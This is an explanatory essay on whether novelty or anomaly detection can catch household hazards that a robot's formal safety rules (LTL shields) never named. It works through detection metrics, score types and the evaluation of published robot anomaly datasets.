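# Can novelty detection flag hazards that a home robot's safety specification never named?

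## Novelty, hazards and what a robot's safety rules can name

A home robot moves among and handles household objects, most of which its makers did not choose and have never seen. Engineers usually approach its safety by writing a safety specification, which lists the states and actions the robot must avoid, and then checking its behaviour against that list. The specification covers only the objects and conditions that its writers thought to name. One proposed remedy is novelty detection, in which software compares the robot's sensor readings with a store of normal data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. To judge whether such alarms could make up for missing rules, it helps to know how the written rules work and where they stop working.

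### How a shield works

A shield is software that checks a robot's intended action against the specification and replaces the action if it would break a rule. Bloem and others proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) later applied the method to machines that learn their own behaviour. They wanted the shield to interfere with a learning controller only when safety required it.

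A robot's safety rules are built from propositions, which are named conditions that are either true or false, such as "a person is within one metre". In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe a labelling function that takes the full state of the robot and returns the set of propositions that hold in it. Their example robot patrols a small office and has eight propositions, including being in the kitchen, being on the epoxy floor and being within wifi range. Propositions can also describe the surroundings, such as whether there is a cup on the table. In a real home, perception software does the labelling. To check whether a person is within one metre, it runs a person detector on a camera image, gets a distance from a depth sensor, and compares that distance with one metre.

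A kitchen robot's safety rules might use four true-or-false propositions: `person_near`, `child_near`, `holding_knife` and `slow`. These allow at most sixteen combinations, so the labelling function assigns every moment in that kitchen one of sixteen labels, whatever else is happening.

The rules are formulas over these labels. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The most useful one here is G, "globally", which means "at every moment". Two rules for the kitchen robot:

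`G (person_near → slow)`

`G ¬(child_near ∧ holding_knife)`

The first means "always move slowly when a person is near", and the second means "never hold a knife while a child is near".

Alshiekh and colleagues use only rules whose violations happen at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. "If the hob is on, eventually turn it off" does not qualify, because the robot could always still turn the hob off later. Adding a deadline makes the rule qualify. *RoboSafe* (2025), a guardrail for robots, gives such requirements a step window by specifying a trigger action, a response action, and the maximum number of steps allowed between them. It checks the requirements before each action and makes the robot replan if it finds a violation.

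The shield has to plan ahead, because checking only the next instant would often be too late. Before the robot runs, a program combines the rules with a coarse model of how the surroundings can change, and treats the result as a game. The environment picks the next label, the robot picks the next action, and the robot loses if play reaches a state that breaks a rule. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the robot can always avoid losing. At run time, the shield allows an action if it is certain to keep the robot inside that set, and otherwise substitutes an action that is. In a second version, the shield acts before the controller chooses, giving it a list of safe actions.

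Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Water may flow in at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with none flowing out, and the valve must stay put for three seconds after each switch. The computed shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow add 6 litres, which would take a tank at 94 to its limit. The 93-litre threshold follows from the rules and the model together, although it is not written in the rules.

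By the same reasoning, the knife rule could stop the robot from ever picking up a knife. If the model allows a child to appear at the robot's side within a single step, the robot can lose from any state in which it holds a knife, so the shield will never let it pick one up. A usable version of the rule needs another proposition, such as "a child is in the room", and a model in which crossing the room takes time. Even a hazard that the specification's authors anticipated may therefore require more propositions than they first expected.

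### Where the guarantee stops

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the sequence of labels and actions always satisfies the specification, provided the surroundings behave as the coarse model allows. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, allowing it could lead to a violation. Both theorems are about labels, and the labelling function is their only connection to the physical world.

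If that function, *f*, assigns the same label to two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, then *f(s)* = *f(s′)*. The shield's inputs are the current label, the proposed action and its record of past labels and actions. If the proposed action and the record are also the same in both states, the shield's output is the same. Tumova and colleagues describe labelling geometrically, as a partition of the robot's state space in which states with the same label belong to the same part.

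Suppose the robot is about to wipe the worktop. In *s* the worktop has only crumbs on it. In *s′* a swollen lithium battery, which can catch fire if crushed or pierced, lies in the path of the cloth. In both states no person is near, the robot holds no knife, and it is moving slowly, so the label is the same. The shield must therefore allow the wiping in both or forbid it in both. Wiping breaks no rule, so under minimal interference the shield allows it. Minimal interference makes a shield tolerable to live with, because the shield stops the robot only for a reason it can derive from the rules, but it also lets the robot press down on the battery.

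The battery is an unnamed hazard, one that no proposition in the specification describes. A sharper camera would not help, because the labelling function discards whatever the camera adds. This differs from a sensor failure, such as a person detector missing a person, where the proposition exists but has the wrong value and a better detector would fix it.

An obvious reply is to name more things, and the logic is no obstacle to that. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, test household agents in simulation against temporal-logic rules, with propositions such as `OvenOn` and `Nearby(Oven, PaperTowel)`. From those two it takes one line to forbid paper towels near a hot oven:

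`G (OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, PaperTowel))`

But someone has to think of paper towels before a rule can name them. A home with 100 kinds of object has 4,950 pairs that might be near each other, without counting which appliances are on. Even a complete list of pairs would not include the shape of a battery. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the simulator supplies the labels, which are not provided in a real kitchen.

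Another approach is to have a language model write specific rules while the robot operates, as Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) do with RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. They argue that methods requiring people to list every safety specification by hand do not suit open-world settings. RoboGuard starts from broad rules, such as not physically harming anyone, and a language model turns these into temporal-logic constraints on the objects and regions in the robot's current map. If a person enters the map, the model can write a constraint about that person.

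This narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. The theorem guarantees a safe plan only "as determined by the safety specifications", and the method requires, among other things, an accurate world model. If the map records the swollen battery as "battery", or leaves it out, the language model has little from which to infer a danger. A person no longer has to name the hazard in advance, but something still has to put it on the map and recognise it as a hazard.

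### Hazard and novelty in one kitchen

Safety engineering has a settled definition of hazard. The draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) defines it as a "potential source of harm", wording taken from an older machinery standard, and covers the significant hazards listed in an annex. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), on machinery, defines it as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". Neither definition mentions how a thing looks or how often anyone has seen it. Here, "hazard" means a source of possible physical harm, whether or not it looks unusual.

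Novelty is relative to a detector's reference set, the data that defines what is normal for it. An observation is novel to the degree that it differs from that set. A birthday balloon is novel to a robot whose reference set contains no parties. Adding a few weeks of parties to the set makes the balloon familiar but doesn't change how dangerous it is.

Since one property concerns harm and the other concerns the detector's data, all four combinations can occur, and one kitchen can hold them all:

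| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A mug the robot has seen every day | A tea towel on a lit hob |
| **New** | A birthday balloon | A swollen battery on the worktop |

This robot's specification consists of the two rules above. It doesn't include the battery or the towel on the hob, so the shield doesn't protect against either.

The towel on the hob counts as familiar because the reference set contains plenty of tea towels and plenty of lit hobs. Whether a detector would find the combination new depends on whether its builder has it compare whole scenes or single objects. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts images into a similar set of four classes, but it defines an anomaly as a breach of what people expect of a place, so the towel on the hob would probably count as anomalous there.

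### The proposal, and four numbers for judging it

Some researchers propose using novelty as a warning of unnamed hazards. In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022) treat anything novel or unusual as a potential hazard because they have no model of what unexpected hazards look like. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) more cautiously recommend anomaly detectors as a way to warn human operators, and leave the problem of telling dangerous anomalies from nuisances to further research.

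A novelty detector is appealing because it needs no list of dangers, only examples of normal life, which are easy to collect. But the proposal depends on two facts about homes that don't follow from the definitions. Most unnamed hazards must fall in the bottom row of the table, because the detector will miss the others. That row must also contain enough hazards, relative to harmless novelties such as balloons, that people keep paying attention to the alarms.

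Each of these has a standard measure. A detector gives every observation a novelty score, a number that rises as the observation becomes less like the reference set, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Here are seven observations with invented scores and a threshold of 0.6:

| Observation | Novelty score | New? | Hazard? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.1 | no | no | no |
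| Kettle | 0.2 | no | no | no |
| Tea towel on lit hob | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| Chair away from the table | 0.4 | no | no | no |
| Newly bought lamp | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Swollen battery | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Birthday balloon | 0.9 | yes | no | yes |

Recall, the share of real hazards that trigger an alarm, is 50% because the detector catches the battery but misses the towel. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless observations that trigger an alarm, is 40% (2 of 5). Precision, the share of alarms that point to a real hazard, is about 33% (1 of 3). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags the towel and raises recall to 100%, but it also flags the chair and raises the false-alarm rate to 60%. Precision also depends on how common hazards are, and they make up a far larger share of these observations (2 of 7) than they would in a real kitchen.

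The fourth number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Hazards are the positive cases here, and the table's two hazards and five harmless observations form ten pairs. The battery scores higher than four of the harmless observations and the towel scores higher than two, so the hazard scores higher in six of the ten pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.6, which is not much better than guessing.

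If "new" is the positive class instead, the same scores give an AUROC of 1, because each of the three new observations scores higher than all four familiar ones. Only the labels have changed, so the detector separates new from familiar observations perfectly but still ranks danger poorly. Mantegazza and colleagues compute their AUROC over anomalous and normal camera frames, so their results measure hazard detection only to the extent that the anomalies they filmed are hazards. The results also don't show how the detector would respond to a balloon.

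## Choosing what counts as new and how to score it

The builder of a novelty detector must choose which data go into the reference set and how to measure an observation's difference from them. Both choices affect which objects count as new, and the builder has to make them without having seen the hazards that the detector is supposed to catch.

### Three possible reference sets

The reference set could be the data that the maker used to train the robot's controller, recordings from many homes, or recordings from the one home where the robot works. Suppose the maker trained the controller in a laboratory kitchen where there was never a birthday party or a swollen battery. The recordings from many homes include birthday parties but no swollen batteries. The recordings from the robot's own home cover four ordinary weeks, and a swollen battery lay on the worktop throughout.

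| Reference set | Birthday balloon | Swollen battery |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's training data | new | new |
| Many homes | familiar | new |
| This home | new | familiar |

In *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) trained a separate detector for each of three places (a simulated tunnel, a factory and a university's corridors), using normal frames from that place as the reference set.

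The controller's training data are a sensible reference set if the concern is that the robot will mishandle things outside its experience. But many controllers now start from networks trained on enormous collections of web images, which probably include both balloons and swollen batteries, so hardly anything in a home would count as new. Recordings from many homes keep common objects from raising alarms. Recordings from one home make the detector sensitive to change, but it then raises an alarm for every balloon. It also treats anything that was present during the recording as normal, and adding to the set later can have the same effect.

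That last problem can be severe, as Balachandran (2026) found by accident in *Decodable but Not Detectable* while checking a detector on scanned office documents. The detector was supposed to flag memos as new, but its AUROC was 0.326, so memos usually scored as less new than the ordinary documents. This happened because memos were in both the network's training data and the reference set. After Balachandran deleted them from both and retrained the network, the AUROC for the same memos was 0.911. Retraining changed the network too, so the reference set may not account for the whole difference. In a second check, Balachandran kept the original network and reference set but tested with advertisements, which were in neither the training data nor the reference set, and the AUROC was 0.936.

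Someone could remove any hazards from the home's recordings before the detector uses them. But they would remove the battery on the worktop only if they recognised it as a hazard, and the detector was meant to save them that work.

The builder also has to decide whether to score whole camera frames or single objects. Mantegazza and colleagues shrink each frame to 64 by 64 pixels. If the frame covered 1.5 metres of worktop, a 6-centimetre battery would be less than three pixels wide. Scoring each object separately avoids this loss of detail, but it relies on an object detector to find the battery and draw a box around it. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes two complications: detectors tend to label unknown objects as a known class, and their confidence varies with the size and position of the box. Scoring single objects also misses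 combinations such as the tea towel on the lit hob.

### Four families of score

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder *E* compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers, and the decoder *D* rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both until they rebuild the reference images well. The novelty score is the error that remains, summed over the pixels:

`s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²`

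The list is too short to describe every possible image, so designers hope the pair will rebuild only normal-looking images well. But a network can also rebuild abnormal images well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The model was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they added noise to pictures of textures, which were not among those classes, the model often restored them accurately. The score also depends on an object's size because it adds up the error over all pixels, so a new tablecloth can produce far more error than a small battery.

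A density model gives each possible observation a probability density *p(x)*, and training raises the density around the reference data. The score is high where reference observations are sparse:

`s(x) = −log p(x)`

Mantegazza and colleagues combine the two ideas by pairing an autoencoder with a density model called Real NVP. Density has a poor record on raw images. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, recount that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles failed to flag photographs of house numbers as unusual. A common explanation, which *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises, is that the density depends mostly on low-level features, such as how neighbouring pixels relate. These features are much the same in many kinds of photograph, so what the picture shows has little effect on the score.

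Feature distances avoid raw pixels. Just before an image classifier picks a label, it computes a list of numbers called features, written *e(x)* here. Mahalanobis distance compares these features with the mean *μ* of each known class *c*:

`s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)`

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies in the reference set and which features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from *e(x)* to the closest reference example, or to the fifth or tenth closest, and doesn't use the means.

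Suppose a single class has two features and four reference objects, at (3, 4.5), (3, 5.5), (7, 4.5) and (7, 5.5). Their mean is (5, 5). The standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, and the two do not vary together. The network then places a balloon at (9, 5), a battery at (5, 7) and a lamp at (5, 5). The balloon is 4 units from the mean along the first feature, which is 2 standard deviations. The battery is only 2 units from the mean, but it differs along the second feature, so it is 4 standard deviations away.

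| Object | Plain distance to mean | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 4 | 2 | 2.06 |
| Battery | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 2.06 |

The Mahalanobis column gives the square root of the formula, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The balloon is the newest object by plain distance, and the battery is the newest by the other two measures. The lamp lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, yet it is as far from its nearest neighbour as the balloon is. If the network had swapped the positions of the balloon and the battery, the balloon would have had the battery's high score.

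The last family uses the classifier's confidence. The classifier computes a number *z* for each known class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is high when even the most probable class has a low probability:

`p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)`

`s(x) = 1 − max over k of p_k`

Suppose a classifier has three classes: mug, kettle and tea towel. A frame showing both a mug and a kettle gives logits of 2, 2 and 0. The highest probability is 0.47, so the novelty score, which is one minus that, is 0.53. The swollen battery is shiny and rounded, and it gives logits of 1, 5 and 0. The classifier labels it a kettle with probability 0.98, so its novelty score is only 0.02.

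Errors on known classes can also be hard to distinguish from novelty. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, the scores of low-confidence errors on known classes overlap with those of new inputs.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 of these scores on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The scores were used to pick out 655 photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. With the threshold set so that 5% of known images triggered an alarm, the best pairing of score and classifier missed 64.4% of the unknown ones. A variant of Mahalanobis distance came first on six of the eight classifiers, though usually by a small margin. The unknown images are hard by design, because they come from ImageNet, where people had mistaken them for one of the known classes. Over half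 show something closely related to the class they were filed under, such as another breed. Miss rates on other test sets are lower, but a swollen battery also closely resembles an ordinary one, so this harder test may be more relevant to household hazards.

The choice of score depends on the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 scores on 56 networks and finds that many work well on conventionally trained networks but get worse when the training differs. Scores that use more of the network's internal features held up better.

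### Far away, or hard to label

Li and colleagues object to the last two families on principle. A feature distance measures whether an input's features are far from those in the training data. A confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which known label applies. What the builder wants to know is whether the input comes from a different distribution than the reference data, and Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement answers that. (They use "out-of-distribution" for such inputs. It is narrower than "novel" in the sense used here, since a rare object from the same source as the reference data is novel without being out-of-distribution.)

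In one demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled about 95% of test images correctly. It was then shown dogs, a class it had not been trained on. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost coincided with those of cats. To recognise cats, the network only had to tell them from vehicles, and features that do this will tend to fit dogs as well.

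The same could happen in the kitchen, because a network can learn to tell batteries from mugs and kettles without learning a feature that separates swollen batteries from flat ones. If it gives both kinds of battery the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. The shield had this problem with its labels, because it had to treat two states with the same label the same way.

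A network trained on only three classes learns unusually little, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with four networks trained on all of ImageNet and three collections of images from outside its classes. For each pairing they trained a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector would have. On the harder collections, even the Oracle could not cleanly separate new examples of known and unknown images. They call its shortfall irreducible error, meaning that no feature-based method could remove it. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might use information in the features that a linear one misses.

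Real detectors did worse than the Oracle, and Li and colleagues traced much of the gap to irrelevant features. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance counts every direction in which the features vary. When they kept only the leading directions and chose how many by checking against the unknown images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others. A home robot's builder doesn't know which hazard is coming, and so has no way to choose the right directions.

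Confidence scores were sometimes low for familiar images and high for new ones. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that showed objects from several ImageNet classes had low confidence scores, and telling them from unknown images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence.

### The fixes that Li and colleagues tried

Li and colleagues tested most of the obvious remedies. One of them, adding a feature distance to a confidence score, helped on textures but not reliably elsewhere. It can't help where known and unknown images share the same features, because the confidence score is computed from those features too.

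Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. This improved detection on most of the test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points on altered versions of the known classes, such as blurred or noisy pictures. A robot with that side effect would be worse at recognising a mug in poor light.

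They also tried giving the network a class for "anything else". The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of anything else were cups and skyscrapers. The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Bayesian methods instead estimate how unsure the network is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the known data accumulate, and in Li and colleagues' test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. An owner would expect a robot's detection to improve the longer it spends in the house.

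Larger networks did miss fewer unknown images. For one confidence score, with 5% of known images triggering an alarm, the share of unknown images missed fell from 80.4% on a mid-sized network to 44.8% on the largest, which had learned from internet-scale data. Li and colleagues stress that the largest network still had over 5% irreducible error, and that some large networks improved sharply after earlier training that had included the supposedly unknown classes. Even so, the scaling results weaken the practical side of their case, because a score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if the network has learned enough features. A builder should probably start from the most broadly trained network that the robot can run.

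In response to the critique, Balachandran called the two sets of findings complementary. A careful tester can correct the mistake of leaving memos in the reference set, but the limit that Li and colleagues describe remains afterwards. Balachandran's own corrected tests showed a similar limit. A classifier given labelled examples of known and new inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

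### Why an exact density does not settle it

The critique also applies to density scores, even though *p(x)* describes the reference distribution directly. Le Lan and Dinh show that the problems these scores have on images would remain even with a perfect model.

Their argument starts from the fact that a density is a probability per unit of something, so it depends on the units. Suppose *f* is an invertible function that converts a measurement *x* into *z* = *f(x)*. No information is lost, because anyone can convert back. In one dimension the densities are related by the change-of-variables formula:

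`p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|`

The density falls where *f* stretches the scale, because the same probability covers a longer interval, and it rises where *f* compresses the scale.

One particular choice of *f* removes every difference. The cumulative distribution function *F(x)* is the probability of a value no greater than *x*, and its slope at each point is the density, so *F′(x)* = *p_X(x)*. Using *F* as the conversion gives

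`p_Z(F(x)) = p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1`

at every point. The rarest reading and the commonest now have the same density, and a density score can no longer tell them apart.

For example, let *x* be the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, with density *p(x)* = 2*x*, so bright pixels are more common than dark ones. The cumulative distribution is *F(x)* = *x*². Cubing the brightness is as reversible as squaring it, but the slope is 3*x*², so the new density is 2*x* / 3*x*² = 2 / (3*x*).

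| Brightness | Density of *x* | Density of *x*² | Density of *x*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

On the original scale, the dark pixel is the unusual one. After squaring the pixel values, neither pixel is unusual, and after cubing them, the bright one is. The pixels are the same in all three cases, and all three densities are exact. Squaring is close to the standard conversion from stored pixel values to physical amounts of light, so whether the dark pixel is an anomaly could depend on the file format.

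Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for practically any ranking of the observations, an invertible conversion that changes only one coordinate can make the density follow that ranking. They also examine typicality, an alternative score based on how close an observation's log density is to the average. It fails in the same way, because converting to a uniform density makes every observation perfectly typical.

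Every camera setting and network layer is a conversion that somebody chose for another purpose, so one could hide batteries without anyone intending it. Conversions can also change rankings based on feature distances. Stretching or rotating the features doesn't affect Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix Σ changes to match, but a nonlinear conversion such as cubing can change its ranking. Stretching a single feature can be enough to change the nearest-neighbour ranking.

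A ratio of two densities does not have this problem. A conversion divides the density of new things, *p_new*, and the density of the reference data, *p_ref*, by the same |*f′(x)*|, which cancels out of *p_new(x)* / *p_ref(x)*. This ratio is also the best possible score, in that no other score catches more new inputs for any given share of reference inputs flagged by mistake. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains this using a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) also defends the ratio as a principled method rather than a mere patch for density scores.

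An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the numerator matters. Reference readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 3 and −3 have the same reference density, so a density score ranks them as equally new. The ratio of new to reference density is exp(2*x* − 2), so a reading of 3 is about 55 times as probable under the new distribution as under the reference one, while a reading of −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the reference one.

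So the ratio needs a description of the new things, and the builder doesn't have one. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that density alone, which needs no such description, ranks inputs as well as the ratio does if new things are spread evenly over the space in which the builder measures density. They suggest that a network's features may be a better space for this than raw pixels. In their tests, density in feature space came close to the leading scores on a ten-class set of small photographs, but on a 200-class set its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59 for the kinds of unknown image closer to the known ones. A single bell curve fitted to the same features reached 0.71. They suspect that their density model was too small for the larger set.

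Hazards in a kitchen are unlikely to be spread evenly over anything. The builder could instead photograph some swollen batteries and estimate *p_new* from those. But *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that there is no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of outlier will carry over to another. The result might detect swollen batteries very well, but a builder who knew to photograph them could have written a rule about them.

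## Testing the detector on hazards it was never shown

A builder who uses photographs of swollen batteries to design a detector can no longer use swollen batteries to test whether it catches unnamed hazards. The test needs hazards that had no influence on the design. The tester still has to think of these hazards, so they can only stand in for the ones nobody thought of. If a detector catches eight out of ten kinds that its builder never used, there is some reason to expect it to catch an eleventh, as long as the eleventh is about as easy to see. Taking thousands of photographs of each kind doesn't increase the sample size for this prediction, which is still ten.

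### What the test has to include

The detector should learn from normal data only. If hazards get into the reference set, the detector treats them as normal, as happened with Balachandran's memos. Test hazards also shouldn't be used to choose the detector's settings. A builder who tries five versions and keeps the one that catches the most test hazards has used those hazards to build the detector, even if they never entered its training data.

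Tuning the detector may require some hazards, so the tester should split them by kind rather than by photograph. Suppose the builder sets the threshold with 50 photographs of swollen batteries and tests the detector on 50 more. High recall would show only that the detector can find swollen batteries. The builder should instead tune on batteries and test on broken glass and spilled bleach. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so splitting them at random puts almost the same picture in both the tuning set and the test set. Each recording, and preferably each home, should go entirely into one set.

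The negatives should include harmless new objects. Imagine a detector that separates new things from familiar ones perfectly but is blind to danger, and a test in which every hazard is new. If a share *h* of the harmless observations are also new, the detector wins every comparison with a familiar object and half of the comparisons with a new one:

`AUROC = (1 − h) × 1 + h × 0.5 = 1 − h/2`

A detector that flags new objects but can't tell dangerous ones from harmless ones gets a perfect AUROC of 1 if the test includes no harmless new objects. Adding a few barely lowers the score. If balloons and lamps make up 2% of the negatives, the detector still gets 0.99, and at 50% it gets 0.75. The tester should therefore report two AUROCs, one for hazards against familiar objects and one for hazards against harmless new objects. This detector would get 0.5 on the second. The tester should also photograph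 hazards, such as the battery, and harmless new objects, such as the lamp, in the same places with the same camera and light. Otherwise, the detector may be separating the photographs by their lighting.

Finally, the tester should report each kind of hazard separately. When every kind is compared with the same negatives, the pooled AUROC is an average weighted by the number of images *n_k* of each kind *k*:

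`AUROC_all = Σ_k (n_k / n) × AUROC_k`

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on 90 photographs of smoke and 0.5 on 10 photographs of broken glass, its pooled AUROC is 0.905. The pooled figure does not show that the detector ranks broken glass no better than chance.

### Neophobia as a design principle

Mantegazza and colleagues built their test for mobile robots around neophobia, the tendency of many animals to avoid things just because they are unfamiliar. Wellhausen and others had already used anomaly detection to keep a legged robot off unfamiliar ground. Mantegazza and colleagues extended this to unexpected hazards in general, arguing that a robot should avoid the unfamiliar whenever failure would be much worse than avoidance. For example, a ground robot can take a slightly longer path over familiar floor, and a planetary rover can stop and wait for instructions.

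The researchers' own case was a drone that inspects aqueduct tunnels, flying for kilometres without contact with its operators. If it crashed, the operators would lose both the drone and any record of what caused the crash. If the drone turns back when it first sees something unusual, they can look at the images and, if it is harmless, tell the system to ignore it on later flights.

Turning back is worthwhile if the chance that an oddity is dangerous, multiplied by the loss from a crash, exceeds the loss from a wasted flight. If a crash is 100 times as bad as a wasted flight, turning back is justified when more than one alarm in 100 is a real hazard. This reasoning suits a tunnel because little in it changes and turning back is easy. A home robot has to handle new objects in ordinary chores such as unpacking shopping, so it can't do them if it backs away from everything new.

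### Three datasets and a small autoencoder

The group collected more than 200,000 camera frames, and only the test frames include anomalies:

| Dataset | Robot | Training frames | Labelled test frames | Anomalous share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Simulated drone | 72,854 | 57,081 | 40% |
| Factory | Real drone | 4,816 | 6,001 | 53% |
| Corridors | Wheeled robot | 25,844 | 17,971 | 45% |

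Their detector is an autoencoder that compresses images of 64 by 64 pixels to 16 numbers. The novelty score is the average absolute reconstruction error per pixel. With far fewer numbers, the network rebuilt even normal frames badly, and with more, it rebuilt the anomalies too well. The group chose 16 by comparing AUROCs. The validation frames contained no anomalies, so those AUROCs must have come from the labelled test frames, which probably inflates the results a little.

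The cameras produce frames of 512 by 512 pixels, so the group tried several ways of fitting a frame to the network. The whole-frame model shrinks each frame to 64 by 64 pixels. The patch models shrink it less or not at all, score random 64-by-64 patches, and combine those scores into one score for the frame.

The whole-frame model did best, with an average AUROC of 0.82 over the three places, compared with 0.55 for the model with full-resolution patches. Results for individual anomalies varied far more. The last column below shows whether each anomaly is a hazard to the robot, according to Mantegazza and colleagues' companion paper, *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*. "Either" means that the anomaly can be a hazard but isn't always.

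| Anomaly | Whole frame | Full-resolution patches | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera defects | 1.00 | 0.90 | yes |
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.10 | no |
| Wet ceiling | 0.87 | 0.88 | yes |
| Floor mats | 0.85 | 0.59 | no |
| Hanging roots | 0.76 | 0.80 | yes |
| Cables on floor | 0.70 | 0.68 | either |
| People | 0.67 | 0.51 | either |
| Cellophane | 0.66 | 0.73 | either |
| Water on floor | 0.63 | 0.72 | either |
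| Dust | 0.54 | 0.61 | yes |
| Tape across the path | 0.48 | 0.25 | yes |
| Screws on floor | 0.48 | 0.55 | either |
| Hanging cables | 0.44 | 0.60 | no |

### Why the small hazards were missed

Shrinking the frame turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into a single pixel, so a screw a few pixels long nearly vanishes. The frame's score is the error averaged over all 4,096 pixels, so even an error of 1 at the screw's pixel would raise the score by only about 0.0002. By comparison, the group plots the scores of its factory frames on an axis marked in tenths.

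Patches keep the detail, but combining their scores can lose it. A given point near the middle of the frame falls inside only about 2% of random full-resolution patches, or roughly 5 out of 250, so averaging all the scores dilutes the effect of those five. The group also tried the score at the 70th to 80th percentile of the patches, which worked slightly better overall, but a screw that affects only the top 2% of patches would barely change it. Taking the highest patch score would preserve the screw's effect, but a single odd patch could then set off an alarm.

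Patches also fail on large anomalies. A patch of a misty frame is a smooth grey square that is easy to rebuild, so the full-resolution model scored misty frames below normal ones nine times out of ten. A builder could run both models and raise an alarm when either score is high, but would get the false alarms of both.

The group left out frames in which a person couldn't clearly see the anomaly at full resolution, which made the test easier for small hazards. The screws that scored 0.48 were therefore visible to a person.

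In another respect the test was harsh, because a robot doesn't need an alarm on every frame, only one early enough to stop. In a demonstration, the factory drone stopped in front of the tape even though the AUROC for tape was no better than chance. It may have stopped because the tape filled more of its view as it approached. For a home robot, the tester should therefore also measure the share of encounters in which the alarm comes before the robot touches the hazard, and the number of alarms per hour when there is no hazard, neither of which can be estimated from one successful demonstration.

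### What the labels measured

The group describes its anomalies as hazards that matter in each setting, but the companion paper classifies mist, floor mats and hanging cables as harmless. The paper also conflicts with the annotated factory video, which marks mist as a hazard.

This affects the factory result most. According to the companion paper, the factory data include 2,812 frames of mist and 365 of tape, so mist makes up 89% of the anomalous frames. Weighting the AUROCs for mist (0.95) and tape (0.48) by those counts gives 0.90, which matches the AUROC that the group reports for the factory. If mist is harmless, that 0.90 mostly measures how well the detector finds a harmless novelty. The tape was the only hazard in the factory. Since mist usually scored higher than normal frames and tape did not, a test of whether the detector ranks tape above mist would probably give an AUROC well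 below 0.5.

Averaged over all three places, the whole-frame AUROC is 0.73 for the five anomalies that the companion paper calls hazards and 0.75 for the three it calls harmless. Eight kinds of anomaly are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results show no sign that the score is higher for dangerous anomalies.

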